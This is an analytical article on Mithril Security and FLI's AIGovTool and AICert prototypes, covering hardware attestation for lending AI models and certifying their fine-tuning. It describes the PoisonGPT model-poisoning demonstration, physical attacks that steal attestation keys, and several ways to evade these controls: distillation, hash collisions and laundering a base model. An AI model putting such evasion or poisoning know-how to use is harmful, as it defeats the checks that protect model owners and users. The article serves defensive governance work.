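# Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute's secure-hardware demonstrations for AI governance

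## The two demonstrations and the attestation they rely on

AIGovTool and AICert are open-source software prototypes that use security features of existing computer chips to let one party check facts about another party's AI model. Mithril Security, a startup in Paris, built them in partnership with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The partners published AIGovTool on 30 November 2023 and AICert on 23 July 2024. AIGovTool lets the owner of a model run it on someone else's machine, limit its use and switch it off, while the machine's owner should have no way to copy the model. AICert produces a signed certificate that links a model to the code and data used in its fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

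Both demonstrations try to solve the same problem. Developers guard a trained model's weights, the numbers it consists of, because anyone who copies them has the model. But outsiders often want to know which model is running behind a service, how much a customer is using it, or what data it learned from, and they mostly have to take the developer's word. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a developer can pass an audit with one model and then put a different one into service, and users will have no way to tell. Publishing all the code and data would not solve the problem, because the same code and data can give different weights on each run. An auditor who repeated the whole training could therefore not confirm the result by comparing files.

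A developer who ships a model to a customer's own machines has a related worry, that someone could extract the weights without the developer finding out. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), the post that introduced AIGovTool, describes extracting the weights in this situation as trivial.

### What the partners wanted

Mithril Security started in 2021 to solve a commercial problem. Companies could either run AI on their own machines, which was safe but costly, or use a cloud service and risk exposing their data, Millet recalls in *Mithril Security Summer Update*. The founders proposed running the model inside a secure enclave, an area protected by the processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Besides hiding a customer's data from the provider, an enclave can hide the provider's model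 from the customer, which is roughly how the company came to work on AI governance. In *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the company argues that laws such as the EU AI Act define desirable properties of AI systems, but that nobody has production-ready technology to enforce them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which was founded in 2014 and organised an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, had a more political aim. Critics of "compute governance", the regulation of AI through the computing power it needs, object that such rules are either unenforceable or enforceable only through intrusive surveillance. FLI presented hardware checks as an answer to that objection. It also hoped that working demonstrations would encourage chipmakers and policymakers to put better security features into upcoming chips. FLI's example was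 the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries, with the weights hidden from those countries and their data kept confidential.

Before the project began, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips. It cited a system that trained a small image-recognition model in an enclave. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes, compared with 12.3 on an ordinary processor, and accuracy was slightly lower. By 2023 the hardware existed, at least for processors, but few people had built governance tools on it. Mithril Security's code repository, *AICert* (2023), dates from July of that year, before the release of AIGovTool.

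### Hashes and signatures

Both systems rest on two standard pieces of cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the hash changes, and, as Red Hat's *Digital Signatures* explains, nobody can deduce the content from the hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a dataset and keep the dataset private. Anyone who later obtains the dataset can compute its hash and see whether the two match. (The same goes for anyone who guesses the right file, so the hash of a well-known public dataset conceals very little.)

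A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key secret and signs with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Signing a message does not make it confidential, according to *digital signature*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency.

A certificate identifies whose key it is. It is a signed statement in which an organisation vouches for the key, and another organisation may vouch for the first in a further certificate. The chain must end at a root of trust, which is a component and an organisation whose signature the reader accepts without further certification. For AIGovTool the root of trust is Intel, which makes the processor, and for AICert it is the cloud provider.

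### How attestation works

Attestation combines hashes and signatures so that a distant party, the verifier, can learn what software a machine has loaded. Details vary between products. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body that promotes the technology, gives a typical exchange, which comes to this:

1. As software loads, the machine records a hash of it. This hash is the measurement.
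2. The verifier opens a secure connection to the machine and sends a fresh random number.
3. A trusted hardware component signs the measurement and the random number together, using a private key that the machine's owner should be unable to extract. The signed result is a quote.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the chip manufacturer or cloud provider.
5. The verifier checks that the quote contains the random number it sent, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

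The verifier can compute the expected hash itself if the software is open source and anyone who builds it gets an identical file. Otherwise, it relies on whoever supplies the list of approved hashes.

The random number stops a machine's owner from passing off an old quote as a new one. Without it, the owner could save a quote while the approved software was running, install something else, and send the saved quote whenever anyone asked. The signature would still be valid. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers, that a matching number shows only that the signing happened after the verifier chose the number. The measurements may be much older, since a server can run for months after it starts. Freshness matters more to the owner of a model in AIGovTool, who needs to know what is running before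 sending the weights, than to someone reading an AICert certificate, which concerns a training run that is already over.

A quote can also cover what the software did. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public program *f* that takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s* and produces an output *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The quote contains the program's measurement *m* and a hash *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). A verifier who has the program, the public input and the output can recompute both values and confirm that *r* came from running *f* on *x* with some secret *s*, without seeing *s*.

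In AIGovTool, the weights correspond to *s*, and the model's owner needs only *m* because the owner's concern is which program will handle the weights. In AICert, the training inputs correspond to *x* and the finished weights to *r*, each hashed separately. A verifier can check the signed hashes without having the weights, but needs the actual file or a hash from a source they trust to match them to a particular model or dataset.

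Jin and colleagues tested their own system by changing a line of the program in 10 trials, a byte of the quote in 100 and the output in another 100. Verification caught every change. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but no evidence that they would stop someone who attacks the hardware and steals the signing key.

### Enclaves hide and attest, TPMs only attest

Much of what AIGovTool and AICert can promise depends on the component that does the signing. In an enclave, as ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes it, data sits encrypted in the machine's main memory. The processor decrypts the data only while the enclave's own code is working on it, and encrypts it again on the way out. An administrator who inspects the memory should see only ciphertext. The processor can also attest to what the enclave loaded. (Some older designs isolate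 software without offering remote attestation, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, leaves them out of its discussion.)

The enclave's starting code is usually not secret, because the processor has to load it unencrypted and the verifier has to recognise it. Secrets go in only after attestation succeeds. Birkholz and colleagues list a standard use very close to AIGovTool, in which a manufacturer wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customer who bought the device, and so releases the model, or the key to it, only after the device passes attestation.

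A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a more limited component that stores keys, accumulates measurements and signs them. Most servers have one on the motherboard. In its comparison of typical products, the Confidential Computing Consortium lists hardware enclaves as providing data confidentiality and TPMs as providing it for "Keys only". The model does not run inside the TPM, so the TPM does not conceal it. A TPM also relies on other software to supply measurements of the machine, and it will sign them even if they are false.

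AIGovTool uses an enclave built on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), while AICert uses a software TPM that the cloud provider supplies. Each choice fits the party that might cheat. AIGovTool guards against the machine's owner, who could copy the model's weights out of memory if they weren't encrypted there. In AICert, the model's builder is entitled to the weights, so the only concern is that the builder might lie about where they came from. The builder rents the machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* states that the cloud provider is trusted.

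Another reason was practical. SGX works only on ordinary processors, and Millet concedes that this makes it quite unrealistic for large language models, which need graphics processors (GPUs). A TPM can attest to the software on a machine with GPUs, but this approach depends heavily on Azure. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, the cloud provider verifies the key that signs the quote. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for its confidential virtual machines, where Azure issues the certificate for that key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) says that such a provider has to guarantee that the private key has not leaked and that the hardware measures and signs correctly. With AICert, the provider could also read the data and the weights during training.

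Descriptions of AICert often blur this. Millet's *AICert v1.0* calls it an "Enclave-Based AI Bill of Materials" (a bill of materials lists what went into a model). The Mithril Security repository describes it as fine-tuning models "inside Mithril OS enclaves". RAND's security guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, lists it alongside Intel's enclave products.

The label "enclave" has some basis. Mithril's operating system blocks nearly all network traffic, and the measurement covers the blocking rules, so a verifier can detect a change to them. But this isolation is done in software and does not keep out whoever operates the underlying machine. Millet lists "Input data is not protected" among AICert's limitations. A reader who takes "enclave" at face value would wrongly expect AICert to keep data secret.

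Even a real enclave can fail to hide its contents. ANSSI judges the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and notes that chip vendors do not promise protection against physical attacks. A borrower in AIGovTool could be such an administrator and have physical access to the server.

### What a valid quote leaves open

Attestation identifies the code that ran but does not establish whether that code is good. If the approved program contains a bug that leaks the weights, a machine running it will pass every check, because the measurement matches. Someone still has to read the program and decide whether its hash belongs on the approved list.

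ANSSI warns that an enclave may load more code after it starts, which the original measurement does not cover. The usual remedy is to have each piece of software verify the next before launching it, and to review the first piece carefully.

Jin and colleagues' system proves that an AI agent's answer passed through a particular safety filter, but the answer may still be unsafe. One of the filters they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe material in their data, and only 59 per cent of what it flagged was unsafe. A dishonest developer could also study the open-source filter and find a way around it. The proof would still be valid, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising it as proof of safety.

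Training data raises the same difficulty. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* says that AICert does not audit code or data for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, and that outsiders need to inspect AICert too. Aguirre and Millet are less careful. They write that a verifier can attest that fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors, but later list detecting poisoned models and datasets among the problems the project has yet to address. The documentation is right, because a certificate can show that a dataset with a certain hash was used, but someone must be able to examine the dataset to find out whether it is copyrighted or poisoned.

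| | AIGovTool | AICert |
|---|---|---|
| Fact proved | A genuine Intel enclave has loaded the agreed code, including the usage limit and off-switch | These weights came from running this fine-tuning code on this base model and data |
| Prover | The borrower, who hosts the model | The model's builder |
| Verifier | The custodian, who owns the model | Anyone who receives the certificate, such as a user, auditor or regulator |
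| Hardware | Intel server processor with SGX; no GPU | Azure machine with a GPU and a software TPM |
| What stays secret, and from whom | The weights, from the borrower | The weights and data need not go to the verifier, who can work from hashes; neither is hidden from the cloud provider |

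## AIGovTool: lending a model without handing over its weights

AIGovTool is meant for a custodian that owns a valuable model and a borrower that wants to run it on its own machines, when the two do not fully trust each other. Mithril Security lists three guarantees the custodian wants. The borrower must have no direct access to the weights, the custodian must get trustworthy figures on how much computing the borrower does with the model, and there must be an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove.

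AIGovTool builds the custodian's terms into the program that runs the model and puts that program in an enclave, where the borrower should be unable to alter it. A licence agreement could contain similar terms, but the custodian would have to rely on the borrower to keep them. Mithril Security compares AIGovTool's approach to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that limits what people can do with a rented film.

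The system has three pieces of software. The custodian runs one server, the borrower hosts the enclave server, and users query the model through a client program.

### Getting the model into the enclave

The custodian first gives the borrower the enclave server, which contains the program but no model. The custodian then starts its own server and sets a budget for the number of queries users may make. When the borrower launches the enclave server, that server connects to the custodian's server and sends a quote. The custodian checks that the quote comes from a genuine Intel enclave running the agreed program, and only then sends the weights.

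The weights have to cross a network that the borrower may control, so the two servers need an encrypted connection. Such connections usually use TLS, the protocol that secures websites. One side presents a certificate containing its public key, and the two sides then agree on a symmetric key, a secret that both encrypts and decrypts their messages. But ordinary TLS only lets the custodian verify whose server is at the other end, and the custodian already knows it is the borrower's.

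Sending a quote over ordinary TLS would not be enough either. A borrower could start a genuine enclave, take its quote, and forward it from a second, unprotected machine. The custodian would see a valid quote and send the weights to the unprotected machine.

Attested TLS prevents this by tying the encrypted connection to the quote. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes a design for SGX. Each time the enclave starts, it generates a new key pair and keeps the private key inside. It hashes the public key, *h* = Hash(*pk*), and Intel's signing component includes *h* in the quote alongside the measurement *m*. The enclave then puts the quote in its TLS certificate.

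The custodian now checks that the signature on the quote traces back to Intel, that *m* matches the agreed program, and that the public key in the certificate hashes to *h*. If the borrower's second machine presents the enclave's public key, it can't complete the connection because it lacks the private key, and if it presents a key of its own, the hash doesn't match. Mithril Security's *Attested TLS* explains the same defence for another of the company's products, which uses a TPM instead of an Intel enclave.

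### Spending the budget

Before running each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has enough budget left. If so, it runs the model and returns the answer. If the budget has run out, it sends the custodian a request for more, which the custodian can approve or refuse.

Suppose the custodian sets a budget of 100 queries. The user gets answers to the first 100, and the 101st triggers a request to the custodian for more. If the custodian grants another 50, the user can continue up to the 150th query. If the custodian refuses, the 101st query fails.

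The custodian uses the off-switch by shutting down its own server. If it does so after the 60th query, the 61st fails even though the user has 40 left, because the enclave cannot get approval. There is no "stop" command for the borrower to intercept. Disconnecting the machine from the network doesn't help, since that also leaves the enclave without approval. Restarting the machine should not help either, because the enclave starts empty and the software underneath AIGovTool keeps no data after an enclave shuts down. The borrower would need the custodian's server again to get the model back.

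The drawback for the borrower is that the model stops working if the custodian's server crashes or the connection fails, just as it would if the custodian used the off-switch. A borrower who used the model for anything urgent would want some guarantee that the server is reliable, and AIGovTool doesn't provide one.

The borrower also has to trust the enclave to some extent. The borrower hosts the program but cannot read its memory, and the program keeps an encrypted connection open to another organisation. A dishonest custodian could write a version that sent users' queries back along with the usage figures. To rule this out, the borrower would have to review the open-source code and check the enclave's measurement for itself.

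### What the demonstration tested

The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a model that checks chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, in an SGX enclave on a third-generation Intel Xeon server processor. It showed a user reaching the query limit, and the enclave rejecting queries after the custodian shut down its server. Both usefully test the second and third demands. The demonstration did not include an attempt to steal the weights, so the case for the first demand depends on SGX itself.

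Mithril Security's instructions for trying AIGovTool use virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft therefore has the hardware, whereas in the lending scenario the borrower has it. Someone who follows the instructions can see that the software works, but won't learn how well the system resists a borrower with a server in its own building.

Another limitation is that the budget counts queries, whereas the custodian wanted to know how much computing the borrower is doing. The difference hardly matters for COVIDNet, because every X-ray takes about the same amount of work to classify. But with a language model, a hundred queries that each produce 50 tokens (word fragments) use up the same budget as a hundred that each produce 20,000, even though the totals are 5,000 tokens and 2 million. A custodian leasing a language model would do better to count tokens or processor time, and the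 same design could accommodate either.

Millet introduces AIGovTool by pointing out that a provider cannot tell whether a client is misusing a model on the client's own machines. AIGovTool lets the provider limit how many queries the client makes and cut the client off if it learns of misuse from another source. But measuring the number of queries does not show whether they are harmful.

A borrower who can't read the weights can still save each query with its answer and train a second model to imitate the first, a technique known as distillation. The copy will usually be worse, but it will have no query limit and the custodian won't be able to switch it off. The limit on the original model slows this down, because 100 labelled X-rays are too few to train much of a model. But a hospital system that used COVIDNet every day would soon have thousands, and the custodian couldn't prevent this without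 making the model less useful to honest borrowers. Millet credits AIGovTool with "robust safeguards against misuse and reverse engineering", which is too strong. If the enclave is secure, it stops a borrower from reading the weights, but it doesn't stop them from collecting enough answers to imitate the model.

### Quarkslab audited BlindAI, not AIGovTool

AIGovTool builds on BlindAI, Mithril Security's earlier software for running models in SGX enclaves. The Future of Life Institute correctly noted at the launch that the cybersecurity firm Quarkslab had audited BlindAI, but a reader could easily take this to mean that AIGovTool had been audited. Quarkslab did its work between January and March 2023, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates AIGovTool's code repository to July of that year. The audit therefore did not cover the query budget, the off-switch or the custodian's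 server.

Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023), summarising the audit for Quarkslab, reported one low-severity vulnerability and seven weaknesses that they classed as informative. They found nothing critical or exploitable.

The vulnerability let someone overload the server's memory by sending it several models. Mithril Security's *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023), the company's reply, explains that only administrators can now upload models. It acknowledges that the server can still be overloaded in other ways, but puts these outside the threat model, the set of attacks a system is meant to withstand. This position is reasonable for AIGovTool too, because the borrower can always unplug the machine, and doing so reveals none of the weights.

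Some of the minor findings show how writing software for an enclave differs from writing it for an ordinary server. The auditors questioned BlindAI's choice of a little-known web-server library. Mithril Security replied that popular networking software is designed for a trusted operating system, whereas in SGX an attacker may control the operating system and, through it, the timing of the enclave's work. The company preferred a small library that its own staff could review, though it accepted that this library probably had bugs that a more widely used one would not.

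The auditors also noticed that the enclave program was unsigned. Mithril Security answered that this did not matter for security, because the client, the program that connects to the enclave, checks the enclave's exact measurement before trusting it. The client also checks that the enclave is not in debug mode, a developer setting that switches off the protection. This is a good answer as long as the client does those checks properly, but the audit did not cover the client. Goudarzi and colleagues recommended strengthening it because it could easily become an entry point for attackers. In AIGovTool, the custodian's server has to check the enclave before sending the weights, so a mistake there could give the model away even if the enclave itself is secure.

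Mithril Security described the audit more favorably over time. In its 2023 reply, the company counted the low-severity vulnerability and said that none of the findings threatened the confidentiality or integrity of users' data. Lauverjat, in *BlindAI Passes an Independent Security Audit by Quarkslab*, reported "no major issues or vulnerabilities", which could mean either no vulnerabilities or no major ones. By summer 2024, Millet wrote that Quarkslab "found no vulnerabilities" and that the review confirmed BlindAI's security. The first claim is slightly wrong, since the company had itself counted one. The second is a larger overstatement, since Quarkslab spent 40 days on the server side of one preview version.

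Maintenance is a more practical concern. One of the eight findings was that BlindAI relied on a data-encoding library whose maintainer had abandoned it, and Mithril Security replied that it was maintaining its own copy. When it launched AIGovTool, which was built on BlindAI, that November, it mentioned that it no longer maintained BlindAI.

AIGovTool's public code has not changed much either. In 2024 Millet announced plans to add GPU support by the end of the year, as well as support for models with several owners and a switch to slow a model down. When Ecosyste.ms last checked the repository, in April 2025, the code had not changed since 30 November 2023, the day of the launch. Mithril Security may have continued the work in private.

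### A borrower who can open the server

The Future of Life Institute described AIGovTool as "not necessarily deployable as is" because ordinary processors run AI models slowly and some hardware attacks still needed mitigation. GPUs would help with the speed, but the hardware attacks have turned out to be a bigger problem than they seemed in 2023.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to a server extracted secrets from the generation of Xeon processors that AIGovTool's demonstration used. The Hacker News (2025) reported that these included a key for signing attestation quotes. A borrower also has physical access, and could use such a key to pass attestation and receive the weights on a machine that doesn't protect them.

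A newer server would not solve the problem. Intel's 2025 security notice *TEE.fail* acknowledges that researchers extended their work to later Xeon generations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the later attack also affected AMD's enclaves and the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

Intel responded that it does not promise its products will protect against someone with this kind of physical access. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and advised customers to keep servers in secure premises or use a cloud provider with good physical security. AMD also considered such attacks out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to cover.

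Intel's technical documents support its account of what the hardware can do. Intel (2026) rates its protection of confidentiality against physical attacks as only partial, and says there is none against an attacker who restores old memory contents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, attributes this to a trade-off that made enclaves much faster but less resistant to physical attacks. However, Schneier has a point about what buyers expect. People often describe enclaves as protecting data from whoever runs the machine, and few buyers will take that to exclude physical attacks by the operator.

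It makes little difference for AIGovTool who is right about the promise. Intel's advice works for a cloud customer, whose provider can guard the building against everyone else, but here the borrower, whom the custodian does not trust, guards the building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes, more generally, that manufacturers did not design current enclaves for untrusted operators working without inspections.

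Sakurai (2026) says in *TEE Anchor* that a hardware fix would require changes to the part of the processor that encrypts memory, and that waiting for those changes is not realistic as of 2026. The alternative is to keep the server away from the borrower, for example by putting it in a data centre that a third party runs and both sides trust.

The custodian would then need to know that the machine was there. As *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out, ordinary attestation does not show whether a program is running on a physically trustworthy machine. Sakurai's solution uses each processor's unique identifier. The data centre's operator signs a certificate for every processor on its premises, and the custodian checks that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the attestation evidence. Evidence from a machine in the borrower's basement would carry a different identifier and fail the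 check, even if the borrower had stolen that machine's signing key. In Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware, the extra step took about 5 milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own chips.

This would make AIGovTool much safer, but it gives up part of the original idea of lending a model to someone who runs it on their own infrastructure. It also shifts trust to the data centre operator. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access the machines inside the trusted organisation.

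If the borrower insists on keeping the server, the custodian could ask for tamper-evident premises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions sealed server enclosures and tamper-evident cameras to protect the area around a chip, and random inspections for devices that can reveal tampering but not prevent it. These measures protect the usage limit better than the weights, because a custodian who finds a broken seal can stop approving queries and end the lease but can't recover weights the borrower has already copied.

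## AICert: tying a model's weights to its training inputs

AICert grew out of a July 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used a published method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which replaces one fact by making a small change to the weights and leaves most other answers as they were. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

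Huynh and Hardouin thought the lookalike name would not be hard to defend against, since Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real one. They were more worried that ordinary testing would miss the edit. The original and edited models differed in accuracy by only 0.1% on the ToxiGen benchmark. This only weakly supports their worry, because ToxiGen tests for toxic language and there was little reason to expect a false claim about the moon landing to affect the score. But a benchmark can catch a false fact only if one of its questions covers it, and an attacker can choose from many facts.

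Anyone who checked a download against a published hash of EleutherAI's genuine weights would have detected PoisonGPT. AICert is meant for a harder case, where the user doubts the developer's account of how it made the model.

### Why an auditor can't just repeat the training

Repeating the training can't confirm a developer's account of it, partly because the weights can come out differently each time. Huynh and Hardouin add that retraining would often cost too much and that the original setup may be very hard to recreate.

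Some of the variation in the weights comes from rounding. A GPU adds up many numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow. The auditor can't use a hash to check whether the new weights are nearly right.

Developers can force many operations to run in a fixed order, though this usually slows them down, and repeating a small fine-tuning run on identical equipment may then give identical weights. Huynh and Hardouin therefore go a little too far when they call exact replication "practically impossible". But to replicate a large model, an auditor would still need the developer's equipment and something like its budget.

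The alternative is to record the training as it happens. *AIBoMGen* (2026) defines an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, as an extension of the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. An AIBOM is a verifiable record of a trained model and the environment that produced it. Aguirre and Millet mention that the US Army asked for information about an AIBOM in November 2023. They also argue that such a document has a serious security hole if nobody can check it by retraining, a problem they try to solve with AICert.

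### A log that nobody can rewind

AICert keeps its record in the Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs) of a TPM. Software can't simply write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only "extend" the register, and the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification for TPMs, defines this operation as

new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement)

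where ‖ means joining two values end to end. If a register starts at 0, and the machine records program A with hash *a* and then program B with hash *b*, the register goes through two values:

*v*₁ = Hash(0 ‖ *a*)
*v*₂ = Hash(*v*₁ ‖ *b*)

To hide program B, someone would have to return the register to *v*₁ by finding a measurement *x* for which Hash(*v*₂ ‖ *x*) = *v*₁. A good hash function makes that infeasible. Arthur and Challener give the same reason in *Platform Configuration Registers* for why nobody can remove a measurement. Recording B before A would give a different final value.

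Restarting the machine clears the good measurements from the registers along with the bad ones, and the machine then records whatever it boots next. The specification allows software to reset certain registers without a restart, but on ordinary PCs and servers these don't include the ones AICert uses.

A TPM will sign false measurements too, so it is important that the boot measurements come first. They identify the operating system, which contains AICert's server program. If that software is the approved version, a verifier has reason to believe what it later records about the data and the weights. A builder running different software could put any hashes into the later registers, but the boot registers would not match those of the approved version.

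### A run from start to finish

The example in Mithril Security's repository fine-tunes TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model with 1.1 billion weights, on 2,000 rows of Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers. By default it uses an Azure virtual machine with one Nvidia A100 GPU. The builder writes a configuration file for Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program, and enters a single command. The run then goes like this:

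1. Azure starts a virtual machine from Mithril's operating system image, and the boot registers record the firmware and the operating system.
2. AICert's server program records a hash of its own certificate in PCR 15. The builder's client checks a quote from the machine and disconnects if the boot measurements are wrong. Otherwise it sends the configuration file.
3. The server downloads TinyLlama and the Alpaca file, hashes them and records the hashes in PCR 14.
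4. Axolotl fine-tunes the model in a container, a package that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. This container has no outside connection.
5. The server hashes the finished weights and records the result in PCR 8.
6. The TPM signs a quote covering the registers. AICert puts this into a certificate and returns it to the builder with the model.

The container must be cut off from the network in step 4 because the training code could otherwise fetch extra data after the server has hashed the inputs. The rules for the machine as a whole are slightly looser and allow DNS queries (the lookups that turn website names into addresses). Attackers sometimes use these queries to secretly send out small amounts of data.

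Aguirre and Millet describe an ideal AIBOM that records the inputs and outputs every time training adjusts the model. AICert records only the beginning and end of a run. This seems a sensible shortcut, because thousands of intermediate hashes would add little if the verifier knows which program ran and what went into it. The hashing also happens before and after training, and Mithril Security reports no slowdown during training itself.

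### Checking the certificate

AICert comes with a verification tool, but the tool does only part of the job.

| Register | What it records | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0–3 | Firmware | The tool |
| PCR 4 | Operating system, including the network rules | The tool |
| PCR 12 and 13 | Kernel command line (start-up options) and system extensions; both must be zero | The tool |
| PCR 15 | The server's certificate | The verifier, by hand |
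| PCR 14 | The base model and other training inputs | The verifier, by hand |
| PCR 8 | The finished weights | The verifier, by hand |

The tool also checks that the containers are the expected ones. It can do all these checks because the parts it checks are the same in every run. Mithril Security explains that AICert does not have the values in PCRs 8, 14 and 15 in advance, so users have to compare those hashes themselves. A success message therefore means only that the approved software ran. The builder would get the same message after training on any dataset, so a verifier cannot learn anything about the model from the message alone.

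In the repository's instructions, the builder creates the operating system image, which also generates the list of expected measurements, and copies that list to the client. This is fine for a builder checking its own machine. But an outside verifier who accepts the builder's list could approve a doctored operating system, because the list would match it. The verifier should build the image independently or get the measurements from someone else it trusts.

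Another practical problem is that other software uses the same registers. According to the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, the common boot program GRUB writes to PCR 8, and other Linux components write to PCRs 14 and 15. If GRUB wrote to PCR 8 first, a verifier would need GRUB's measurements as well as the weights to reproduce the final value. Mithril's operating system may well avoid this clash, but its documentation is confusing on the point. The Mithril Security overview lists PCRs 0 to 13 as boot registers but puts the finished weights in PCR 8.

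The example also identifies its inputs with SHA-1, an old hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Nobody has a practical way to make a new file that matches the hash of an existing one, so an attacker couldn't use this weakness to replace TinyLlama. But a builder that creates its own dataset could prepare two versions with the same hash, train on the bad one and show auditors the good one. This would take some skill, but it matters because AICert is supposed to keep the builder honest. Recording a SHA-256 hash of every input file would fix the problem. Mithril Security's documentation mentions both functions but doesn't make clear whether AICert already does this.

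The certificate includes a figure for the computing used, as reported by the training software. Mithril Security argues that this is more accurate than multiplying the GPU's top speed by the training time, which gives only an upper bound. That is probably right for an honest run, but there is no independent meter to check it. The figure also covers only one run. Aguirre and Millet worry that developers will under-report how much training went into a model, and AICert makes this easy. A developer could do most of the fine-tuning elsewhere, use the result as the "base model" in AICert, and get a certificate for a short final run.

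### What the certificate proves about the model

A carefully checked certificate can help an auditor investigate one of Aguirre and Millet's concerns, that developers will train on the questions in safety tests to improve their scores. An auditor with the certificate and the Alpaca file could search the file for those questions and be confident that the fine-tuning used no other data.

The certificate doesn't cover how the base model was made. It contains only a hash of the finished model. TinyLlama's full name indicates that it was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Even if each of the 2,000 Alpaca rows contained 500 tokens, the fine-tuning data would come to a million tokens, or one three-millionth as much.

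This undermines some of the partners' claims about AICert. Mithril Security advertises that builders can prove their model "was not trained on copyrighted, biased or non-consensual PII data" (PII is personally identifiable information). At most, they can prove this about the fine-tuning data, and only after someone has inspected it. Aguirre and Millet's claim about backdoors has the same problem.

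AICert could certify a descendant of PoisonGPT. An attacker could fine-tune the edited model on the harmless Alpaca data and receive a valid certificate. The false fact might well survive such light training. The certificate would correctly identify the base model as the one from "EleuterAI". A verifier who compared its hash with that of EleutherAI's original would notice the difference, but one who read only the name might not. If the attacker had trained the base model from scratch, there would be no original to compare it with.

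Secret datasets are another gap, since outsiders would have only the hash. An auditor could examine the data under a confidentiality agreement, confirm that its hash matched, and report the findings, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor. AICert accepts only data that is publicly available online, so this problem is mostly theoretical for now. Even with public data, the verifier needs the data to stay online or to have kept a copy.

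Most people also use AI models through an API, which connects them to a model on the provider's machines. They never receive the weights, so they can't hash them to check whether the provider has switched models since the audit. Aguirre and Millet say users must have a way to identify the model they are talking to, but AICert doesn't provide one.

Mithril Security had a possible solution in another product, BlindLlama, which runs models for users on an attested machine. The company says BlindLlama uses a TPM to measure the model's weights as well as the server code. If a provider used both products, a user could check that the hash of the weights being served matched the hash on the AICert certificate.

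### Microsoft as the trusted third party

AICert relies on Microsoft as a trusted third party, although Aguirre and Millet write that modern hardware makes a secure AIBOM possible without one. *AIBoMGen* more openly describes its own system's training platform as a neutral third party and the root of trust.

AICert's software TPM is called a virtual TPM, or vTPM. Intel's *Trusted Platform Modules and Measured Boot* (2025) explains that a vTPM usually runs in the hypervisor, the program that lets one physical server host many virtual machines. Microsoft says its vTPM runs outside the reach of any virtual machine, which should stop a builder who rents a virtual machine from tampering with the record. But Microsoft controls the hypervisor, so a dishonest Microsoft insider with enough access could alter the training data in memory after AICert had hashed it, or make the vTPM sign false values.

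Many users could accept this. Microsoft has little to gain from faking a certificate for a small startup, and a customer may reasonably trust Microsoft more than a startup it has never heard of. The certificate would be much less convincing if Microsoft had trained the model itself.

The partners had a good reason to choose Azure. Millet says in *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI* that Microsoft was willing to provide a root certificate for checking the vTPM's signature. Some other cloud providers give the public key only to the person renting the machine. With AICert that person is the builder, so an outsider would have to trust the builder about which key was genuine.

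Millet compares the vTPM with Nvidia's H100, a GPU that can encrypt data while working on it. The vTPM works with any GPU and adds no slowdown, but it doesn't encrypt memory. The H100 does, usually losing less than 5 per cent of its computing throughput, but it needs an Intel or AMD processor with matching protection. Millet recommends the vTPM to people who trust their cloud provider and the H100 to people who don't.

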